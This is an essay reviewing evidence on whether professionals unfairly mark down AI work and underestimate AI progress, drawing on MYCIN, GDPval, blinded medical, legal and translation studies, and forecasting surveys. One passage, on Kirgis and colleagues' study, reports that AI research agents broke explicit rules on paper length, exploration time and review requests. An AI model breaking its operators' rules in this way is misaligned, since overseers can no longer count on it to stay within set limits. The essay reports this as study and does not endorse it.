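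Radiologists may have recommended screening because they earn their living reading mammograms, or because they know more than other doctors about what a mammogram can detect. An organisation that already favours screening may also be more likely to put a radiologist on its panel, in which case the radiologist didn't cause the recommendation. Primary care doctors have their own perspective, because they see the patients who go through weeks of worry over a false alarm. The pattern fits bias among radiologists, bias among primary care doctors, or an honest difference in what each group knows.

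Twelve guidelines is also a very small sample. The odds of recommending routine screening were about six times as high when the panel included a radiologist, but the result wasn't statistically significant. A later review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues put the relative risk at 2.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 4.77, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. They found that financial conflicts of interest were associated with favourable recommendations for drugs and devices, but were uncertain whether other interests, such as a medical specialty, had any effect.

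Even a clear link between specialty and conclusion wouldn't show which conclusion was wrong. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts in prevention and primary care, used to advise women in their forties to decide individually whether to be screened for breast cancer, according to its *Clinician Summary*. Its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) recommended a mammogram every other year from the age of 40. Someone who had dismissed the advice of the earlier panels with radiologists as self-interested would have dismissed a conclusion that primary care experts later reached. This doesn't prove that the earlier panels were right, since the evidence had changed in the meantime.

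## Do practitioners mark AI work down?

Nobody controlled what the mammography panels knew, so their disagreements had several possible causes. In a rating experiment, researchers can hide where a piece of work came from or lie about it. A team at Stanford University learned the value of hiding the source in the 1970s while testing MYCIN, the program that recommended antibiotics. The team needed three attempts to get a result it could interpret.

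### MYCIN

In the first study, five members of Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in their blood. They knew the advice came from a computer, and the approval rate was just under 75%. The team's own account, *The Problem of Evaluation*, mentions evidence that the doctors were using "different (and perhaps more stringent) criteria" than they would for a human consultant. The doctors also complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a printout of MYCIN's questions, and wondered how the program could get one.

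For the second study, the team recruited ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, and gave them the patients' charts. These specialists also knew they were judging a program, and one commented that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Approval was again about 75%, although the team had improved MYCIN since the first study. The team had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before any hospital used it. They began to wonder whether specialists disagreed with one another too much for anyone to score that high.

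Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore hid the source and added people to the comparison. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists at other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

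| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most raters approved (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 |
| Five faculty members, average | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

Raters approved about 75% of cases when they knew about the computer and 7 out of 10 when they didn't, although approval should have risen if knowing had made the earlier raters harsher. This doesn't show that knowing had no effect, because nearly everything else changed too. The third study covered a different disease, used deliberately hard cases, and had raters compare ten prescriptions instead of reviewing one. With only ten cases, one more approval would have raised the result by ten percentage points.

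The comparison with humans made MYCIN's results look better. A 75% approval rate had looked disappointing next to a target of 90%, but the faculty members averaged 44% by the same measure. MYCIN's advice may have been equally good in all three studies, but the team had no way to recognise this in the first two. None of the three studies collected marks for human work that carried a name, so nobody can calculate a label effect from them.

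The specialists also disagreed with one another a great deal. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives 59% as the average rate at which two of them agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight specialists. The other four preferred penicillin with a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. They didn't know about the computer, so prejudice against it can't explain their verdict, and they would have rejected their colleagues' prescription as well.

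Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, later treated the specialists as additional prescribers and had them judge one another's recommendations. The specialists averaged about 70%, and half scored higher than MYCIN. So MYCIN did at least as well as Stanford's faculty, but it did not outperform every leading specialist in the country.

### GDPval

OpenAI has since used a similar design on a much larger scale. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, editors and mechanical engineers. People in these jobs, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote the tasks from their own work. A typical task would take a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's, with the names removed. Each comparison took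 more than an hour on average. Three people graded each of the system's three attempts at each of these tasks, for 1,980 comparisons per system.

In the first results, published in September 2025, the graders judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. In April 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures include ties, so they don't show how often the graders preferred the AI's work.

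OpenAI has not updated that comparison in its launches of stronger models. The only GDPval score in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, is from a variant, GDPval-AA, which ranks AI systems on an Elo scale like the one for chess players. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement of that model had no GDPval score at all. OpenAI's economists still used GDPval results in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a December report on business customers. The April figure probably understates what current systems would score.

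GDPval didn't tell graders which work was AI-made, so it can't show whether practitioners mark AI work down when they know what it is. Under those blind conditions, by 2026 graders rated the AI work as good as or better than the human work in more than four comparisons out of five, even though every grader belonged to an occupation that the systems might partly take over.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was also imperfect. They removed names from the files but did not change the style of the writing. OpenAI's systems used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. If some graders recognised AI work and penalised it, the published scores are too low. Graders who use AI every day may also have recognised it and favoured it.

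An attractive layout could also have swayed the graders. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the work was plain text, but 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint slides. The graders may have overvalued good formatting. But the tasks with plain-text answers came from different occupations, so Claude may instead be better at work that needs slides.

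Two graders agreed 71% of the time. To see how bad the failures were, the researchers asked more professionals to rate some of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These professionals preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings and called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%. In most of the rest, they found it usable but weaker than the human version. A loss on GDPval therefore rarely means that the AI's work was dangerous, and fairly often means that professionals had different preferences.

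### OpenAI's stake in GDPval

OpenAI designed the test, paid the graders and sells the systems they judged. Tejal Patwardhan, the paper's first author, told Axios in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that GDPval was a key way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so when OpenAI reports a high GDPval score, it comes close to saying that it is achieving its purpose.

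There is no sign that OpenAI influenced individual grades, and it published first-round results in which a competitor won. Its interest is more likely to have affected what the test covers. The tasks are all computer work and come with complete instructions and all the necessary files. The system gets one attempt and has no client to question. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Professionals who say that half their job is finding out what the client wants can fairly object to the headline score. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI accepts much of this and plans more interactive versions. It also reports that it successfully trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval. A developer that trains for its own test can raise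 the score more than the ability it is meant to measure.

The graders may not represent their professions either. Participation was voluntary, and an accountant who thinks AI threatens accountancy is less likely to apply for paid work at OpenAI than one who finds it interesting. Each grader also had little to lose, since one grade among 1,980 won't put anyone out of work. GDPval is good evidence that practitioners can judge AI work favourably, but weaker evidence of how a committee chosen by a professional association would judge it.

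### Blinded doctors and lawyers

Health professionals had preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' before GDPval. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023) used 195 medical questions that verified physicians had answered on Reddit. Health professionals compared those answers with ChatGPT's without knowing the source, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated ChatGPT's answers good or very good about three and a half times as often as the physicians'. But ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long, and the physicians were answering strangers for free, so the study did not compare ChatGPT with doctors' best work.

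The emergency-room study that NPR covered in 2026 was a fairer test. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital and asked for a diagnosis at several stages of each visit. Two other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 was exactly right or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. At admission, o1 scored 82% and the physicians 79% and 70%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

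The researchers also asked the scoring physicians to guess which diagnoses came from AI, and they mostly said they couldn't tell. That makes this study better blinded than GDPval, partly because a short list of diagnoses reveals much less about its author than a slide deck does. Prejudice therefore had little chance to affect the scores, and the doctors gave AI higher marks than their colleagues. But there were only two scorers, and another pair might have drawn the line between "very close" and "wrong" elsewhere.

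In law, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with upper-level law students. The students did six legal tasks, some with OpenAI's o1-preview, some with the legal research tool Vincent AI and some with no AI, and graders marked the results blind. Both tools improved the quality of the work overall. With o1-preview, the students' analysis went deeper but contained some invented material. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI. The graders were marking work people had produced with AI's help, so the trial is weaker evidence of how they would judge work done by AI alone.

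In GDPval, lawyers judge work produced by AI, but the 220 graded tasks include only five from each occupation. Nine comparisons on each of five tasks are enough to detect a very large difference, but far too few to show how lawyers as a profession rate AI.

### When only the label changes

None of these blinded studies can show how the same people would have marked the same work if it had been labelled. Gaube and colleagues came closer in *Do as AI say* (2021). They showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some of the physicians that it came from an AI system.

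Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI. Doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but less expertly, did not. This fits the idea that having a stake in the work causes the penalty, since reading X-rays is a radiologist's livelihood and only a small part of the other doctors' jobs. If the raters were using the label as a substitute for checking the advice, we would expect the other doctors to mark it down more, because radiologists are better able to check it.

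But radiologists differ from other doctors in experience as well as in what they stand to lose. They had worked with automated aids for reading mammograms for years, and many had found that these produced a lot of false alarms. A radiologist who remembered that had a better reason than an emergency physician to doubt a new system. Gaube and colleagues did not vary how much any radiologist stood to lose, so their experiment can't separate the effect of fear for one's job from the effect of past experience.

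The label also affected the doctors' stated opinions more than their decisions. When the advice was wrong, their own diagnoses got worse, regardless of where they believed it came from. An evaluation that only collects opinions of AI could therefore overstate the resistance a hospital would meet in practice.

Clinicians may also think less of a colleague who uses AI. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang et al., 2025) describes a study in which 276 clinicians read about a doctor who either relied on generative AI, used it to check a decision, or didn't use it. They rated the doctor who relied on AI as the least skilled. Presenting AI as a way of checking reduced the penalty but did not remove it. The clinicians were judging the doctor, not the AI, and it's reasonable to wonder whether someone who relies on a tool could manage without it. But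 the result suggests that a doctor on an evaluation panel might have a reputation to protect as well as an income.

The public reacts to the label too. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed the same kind of advice to 2,280 people with no professional stake in medicine, attributing it to a doctor, to AI or to a doctor using AI. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when AI was involved, and were less willing to follow it. The effect was milder for legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) found that people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on advice from an AI system than on a lawyer's. That preference disappeared among people who knew the source, who were about equally willing to act on either.

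A label effect among professionals is not enough to show that they are defending their jobs, because AI models, which have no jobs to defend, show it too. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used short literary passages, some by the French writer Raymond Queneau and others by GPT-4, and gave some of them false labels. Believing that a person had written a passage shifted readers' preferences towards it by 13.7 percentage points. When 13 AI models judged the passages, the shift was 34.3 points. The models had probably absorbed the prejudice from human writing.

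*Defending humankind* (Millet et al., 2023) examines a different threat, to the belief that humans are unique. People judged art as less creative when they thought AI had made it, and the penalty was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. That belief might well be stronger among lifelong painters. But the participants weren't artists with commissions to lose, so the study didn't test how a threat to income affects judgments of AI work.

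So people in general mark work down when they think a machine made it, and in the X-ray experiment the radiologists, whose work was at issue, did so while other doctors did not. None of these experiments varied the threat to the rater's job. An experimenter could do that fairly easily, for example by having half of the radiologists first read a credible forecast that hospitals will need fewer of them, then comparing the two groups' ratings.

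### Faults that experts notice

A professional may also mark AI work down because it is worse in ways that other people miss. The clearest evidence comes from translation. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers, recruited online for small paid tasks, who judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* with professional translators as raters, again without telling them which version was which.

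The translators had no clear preference about which version of a single sentence better preserved the meaning, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. A machine that translates each sentence separately may give the same person or product two different names in one article, which can't be seen in an isolated sentence. If the translators had simply been hostile to machines and able to recognise their work, they should have marked the single sentences down too.

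Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared experts with lay raters more directly in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators read whole documents, marked every error and classified it by type and severity. Crowd workers had already given the same translations an overall score. The translators ranked the systems quite differently and clearly preferred the human translations, while the crowd had rated some machine translations as highly as human ones or higher. The translators had a stake in the result and the crowd didn't, so a reader who considered only the raters' interests would trust the crowd.

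There are two good reasons not to put the professionals' lower marks down to self-interest. Anyone who knows both languages can check whether a phrase marked as an error is wrong. Freitag and colleagues also found that the best automatic measures of translation quality, which have no translation work to lose, agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd did. The systems in these studies are long obsolete, so the results are little guide to how well AI translates now. But they do show that a professional's lower mark can be the more accurate one, and that asking professionals to point to each fault is a simple way to check.

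Creative writing is harder to judge because there is no original to check it against. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers trained at leading creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, as did several AI systems. Trained writers and ordinary readers then compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who had written them.

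When the AI systems worked from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. Their odds of choosing the AI passage for quality were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. Ordinary readers were divided. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, or trained it further, on each author's complete works. After that, the trained writers favoured the AI, by odds of 1.87 on quality and 8.16 on faithfulness to the author's style.

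Those writers chose AI work once it had improved, even though their profession is openly worried about AI and some of them might one day compete with it for the same readers. This shows they were not committed to rejecting whatever a machine produced. Earlier AI prose had been full of clichés, which the fine-tuned versions largely avoided.

Clichés may not have been the only reason for the first verdict. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the original AI passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers may have recognised the original passages just as easily. If so, the test was not really blind, and they could have marked the passages down partly because an AI wrote them. Fine-tuning removed both the faults and the signs of AI authorship, so the researchers could have separated the two effects by varying the stated author of the fine-tuned passages.

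### AI researchers as the incumbents

AI research is an occupation that AI might take over. It has no licence or union, but its members review one another's work and decide what counts as a contribution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an AI agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to an AI model and the necessary computing power to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

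The graders almost certainly knew the paper was the agent's, because they had agreed to let an agent attempt a question that was still unpublished. They were also unusually close rivals of the agent, which was competing with work that had taken them months. In Li's model of grant review, such reviewers are both the best informed and the most likely to be biased. They might mark down a sound approach because it differed from their own.

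The agents' logs provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the graders' opinions. Both agents did the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They also broke explicit rules about paper length, exploration time and how often to request a review from an AI tool. These findings come from the research team rather than from the graders' stated reasons. Kirgis and colleagues also published the expert reviews, so others can check whether the graders' reasons match the findings.

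The research team also has a stake in the result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the study, are known for arguing that AI will change the economy gradually, over decades, and two failures by AI agents fit that argument. OpenAI has the opposite interest in GDPval.

The study lacks the kind of human comparison that vindicated MYCIN. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of the papers it receives, nearly all of which are written mainly by people. A competent outside researcher with six days and the same question might also have produced a paper that the original authors would reject. Their verdicts would have been much easier to interpret if they had judged two unlabelled papers, one from an agent and one from such a researcher.

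In one case, blinded reviewers judged an AI system's work more favourably. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the AI Scientist, which goes from an idea to a finished paper without human help, and submitted three of its papers to a workshop at another leading conference with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written but not which ones, and they scored one of the three high enough for acceptance. But workshops accept weaker papers than main conferences do, and the system chose its own topics, which is much easier than answering someone else's question.

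Kirgis and colleagues chose expert graders because they consider blind peer review overstretched, partly random and often poor in quality. This is a reasonable concern, because a hurried outside reviewer may miss a flaw that an author would see at once. But using these experts meant giving up blinding. Five papers judged under two quite different sets of conditions can't show how much expertise and the lack of blinding each contributed to the result.

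Employers have a different incentive, because they could save money if AI did the work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), a test of six AI models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capability. This result is compatible with a much older model's score of 84.9% on GDPval, because the two tests measure different things. A GDPval grader judges which of two documents is better, while an employer wants to know whether the work is good enough to use. An AI system could beat a professional's single attempt in most comparisons and still fall below a standard that employees reach after asking questions and revising.

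Of the studies in the table, only those of X-ray advice, medical advice and literary passages changed the label while keeping the work the same. The others show which way practitioners leaned, but the quality of the work, rather than the label, could explain why.

| Study | Raters | Blinded? | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, first two studies | Infectious disease specialists | No | Unclear, no human comparison | About 75% approval |
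| MYCIN, third study | Eight outside specialists | Yes | For AI over the faculty average | 65% acceptable, against 55.5% |
| Reddit medical questions, 2023 | Health professionals | Yes | For AI | Preferred in 78.6% of evaluations |
| GDPval, September 2025 | Professionals in 44 occupations | Partly | Near parity | 47.6% wins or ties for the best system |
| GDPval, April 2026 | Professionals in 44 occupations | Partly | For AI | 84.9% wins or ties |
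| Emergency diagnoses | Two physicians | Yes | For AI at triage | 67% right or very close, against 55% and 50% |
| X-ray advice | Radiologists | Label varied | Against the AI label | Lower rated quality |
| X-ray advice | Other physicians | Label varied | No clear effect | None detected |
| Medical advice | Public | Label varied | Against the AI label | Less reliable, less empathetic |
| Literary passages | Public | Label varied | Against the AI label | 13.7 percentage points |
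| Machine translation, 2020 systems | Professional translators | Yes | Against AI | Human versions ranked clearly higher |
| AI prose before fine-tuning | Trained writers | Partly | Against AI | Odds of 0.13 on quality |
| AI prose after fine-tuning | Trained writers | Yes | For AI | Odds of 1.87 on quality |
| AI agents' research papers | Authors of the original papers | No | Against AI | Both of two rejected |
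| AI Scientist papers | Workshop reviewers | Yes | Mixed | One of three above the acceptance threshold |

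## Do practitioners expect too little of AI in their own field?

A rating of finished work is only as reliable as the rater, but anyone can check a dated forecast once the date has passed. People with no stake in a field can also forecast the same events as its practitioners. If both groups make the same mistake, the practitioners' stake isn't needed to explain it.

### Biologists

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) about the danger that AI might help someone cause an epidemic. One question was when an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*,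 and 57 expert virologists helped develop it.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The superforecasters' predictions were also years too late, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

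The institute arranged the comparison between o3 and the virologists only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had no such result to consider. They were as wrong about AI's current abilities as about its future ones, since they thought it was at least five years away from something it was about to do.

Fear for their jobs is an unlikely explanation, because biosecurity researchers would, if anything, attract more attention and funding if AI turned out to be dangerous. The median expert thought that AI this capable would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. People do resist frightening conclusions, as the heavy coffee drinkers did in Kunda's study, but that would apply to the superforecasters too.

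In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it had earlier found that domain experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three general AI benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, academic knowledge and the reading of long texts.

Biologists have also expected too much of AI. In a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, such as growing human cells and assembling DNA. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI systems from the summer of 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report 77 people's predictions of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

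| Forecasters (median) | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no detectable difference, and the virologists' forecasts were the furthest off. Most of their error came from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI, which they put at nearly a third. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it is to learn. The virologists' median forecast was 10 points higher with AI than without, compared with 8 points for the superforecasters. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

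### Mathematicians

The best-documented forecasts about AI in mathematics came from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The respondents gave an even chance that by 2050 AI could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input.

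In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, so people may dispute whether the agents worked without human input. The AI researchers' forecast was still off by more than two decades, though they had no mathematical careers to protect and a success for AI would have reflected well on their own field.

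Few of mathematicians' own predictions are precise enough to score. In February 2026 a team of 11 launched First Proof, a set of ten research questions that they had solved but not published. Entrants had a week to get AI to answer them. The mathematician Tamara Kolda wrote in introducing the project that mathematicians were "finally calling the industry's bluff" (*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*). Howlett (2026) concluded that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians" (*First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

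Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half of the problems, with varying amounts of human help. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the team was "quite impressed". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946.

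Given these results, Kolda's "bluff" seems a poor description of what AI companies had. But it would be unfair to count either Kolda's remark or Howlett's verdict as a failed forecast of capability, because neither included a date or a threshold, and Howlett's was about replacing mathematicians, who also choose problems and teach.

### AI researchers on their own job

AI researchers have predicted that their own work will be automated. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines could do certain jobs better and more cheaply than people (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The table gives the median answers, in years from 2016, by where respondents took their first degree.

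| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |

The 2023 survey asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

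Self-flattery may be part of why AI researchers put surgery before AI research, but they also know which parts of their own work are hard and see surgery only from outside. Surgeons might well choose the reverse order for the same reason. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because the earliest median for AI researchers is 2096.

The wording of such questions also has a huge effect. In 2023 the respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Wording can't explain why the respondents placed AI researchers after surgeons, because the survey asked about both in the same way, but the gap suggests that nobody should take the exact dates seriously.

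There are early signs that AI research won't wait until 2096 to change. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, estimated what this meant for their research output. In the simplest version of the model,

increase in research output = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If *M* is 8 and *β* is one half, output rises about 2.8 times. AI code may be more long-winded or less useful, so Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some colleagues disagree with the analysis. Even the full 2.8 would be far from replacing researchers, but their work has already changed a great deal only ten years after the 2016 survey.

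Workers' opinions on automation are often about what they want. Stanford's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) compared 1,500 workers' wishes about automating tasks in their own jobs with 52 AI experts' ratings of what AI could do. A gap between the two doesn't show that the workers underrate AI, because they may not want AI to do a task even if they think it can. The experts may also have had an interest in rating AI highly. To find out who was wrong, researchers would have to ask both groups about capability and then test AI on the tasks.

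### Programmers

Programmers have made the opposite mistake and expected too much of AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

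The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The measured times came from the programmers' own records of each task, so their overall impression didn't match the figures they had reported themselves.

Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine learning experts 38%, which would cut the same task to about 37 minutes. The economists had no obvious stake, and they knew the details of the trial. Knowing the work made the programmers' predictions slightly more accurate than the outsiders', but they also expected AI to save time when it actually added time.

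The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The participants also knew their projects so well that AI had relatively little to offer them. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other work or later systems, and METR's next experiment suggests they were right.

That experiment began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand.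 METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to keep people who were keen on AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of this second experiment, estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The programmers seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up, though they were poor judges of the size of the speedup.

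In a survey METR (2026) published in May, 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers estimated how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the programmers in that trial. The two groups were mostly different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial is a good reason to distrust the survey.

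The programmers in the trial overrated AI even though they have an interest in it being bad at programming. But they were judging a tool they controlled, which Cordasco and colleagues would expect professionals to welcome, so the result is weak evidence of how programmers would judge a system meant to replace them.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work led to modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hinton was an outsider to medicine and had a stake in AI, since he worked part-time for Google.

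Ten years later, the US still has work for radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that they earned $571,000 on average in 2025 and that demand for them is growing. Dans (2026) writes in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* that demand has risen 26% since the prediction and that nearly all radiologists use AI daily. Both of Dans's claims deserve some caution because he is a commentator. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong.

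Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. This is weaker evidence against Hinton than it sounds, because technicians position patients and operate scanners, and his prediction was about reading the images.

Salaries and vacancies show that Hinton's career advice was bad, but they don't show how well AI reads scans. If AI makes each scan quicker to read, hospitals may order more scans and still need as many radiologists. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for their reports. A fair test of Hinton's claim about capability would compare AI and radiologists on the same scans, using later biopsies or follow-up to check which readings were right.

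Employers have made a similar mistake about jobs more recently. In a 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but a year later only 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Even so, 39% of the 2026 respondents expected cuts in the following year.

### Stake, ignorance or fast change

A practitioner may expect too little of AI because she has a stake in its failure, because she doesn't know what the latest systems can do, or because fast change is hard for anyone to forecast. Three of the forecasts above can be used to compare practitioners with people who have less at stake.

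| Question | Practitioners | Outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI match the top team of virologists? | After 2030 | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| How many novices with AI will complete the laboratory tasks? | 40% (virologists) | 16% (superforecasters) | 5.2% |
| How will AI change programming time? | 24% less | 39% less (economists) | 19% more |

The virologists and superforecasters both expected too little of AI, while the programmers and economists both expected too much. Comparing practitioners with outsiders is imperfect because outsiders may get their beliefs from practitioners. A superforecaster who reads what virologists write about AI could pick up their bias without sharing their stake. But that can't explain why the economists were more optimistic than the programmers.

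Ignorance of recent systems better explains some errors. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best AI score was 2% until o3 raised it to 24%, so anyone who didn't know about o3 would have started their forecast far too low. Participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 predicted a year-end score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low, so keeping up with the news doesn't prevent every mistake.

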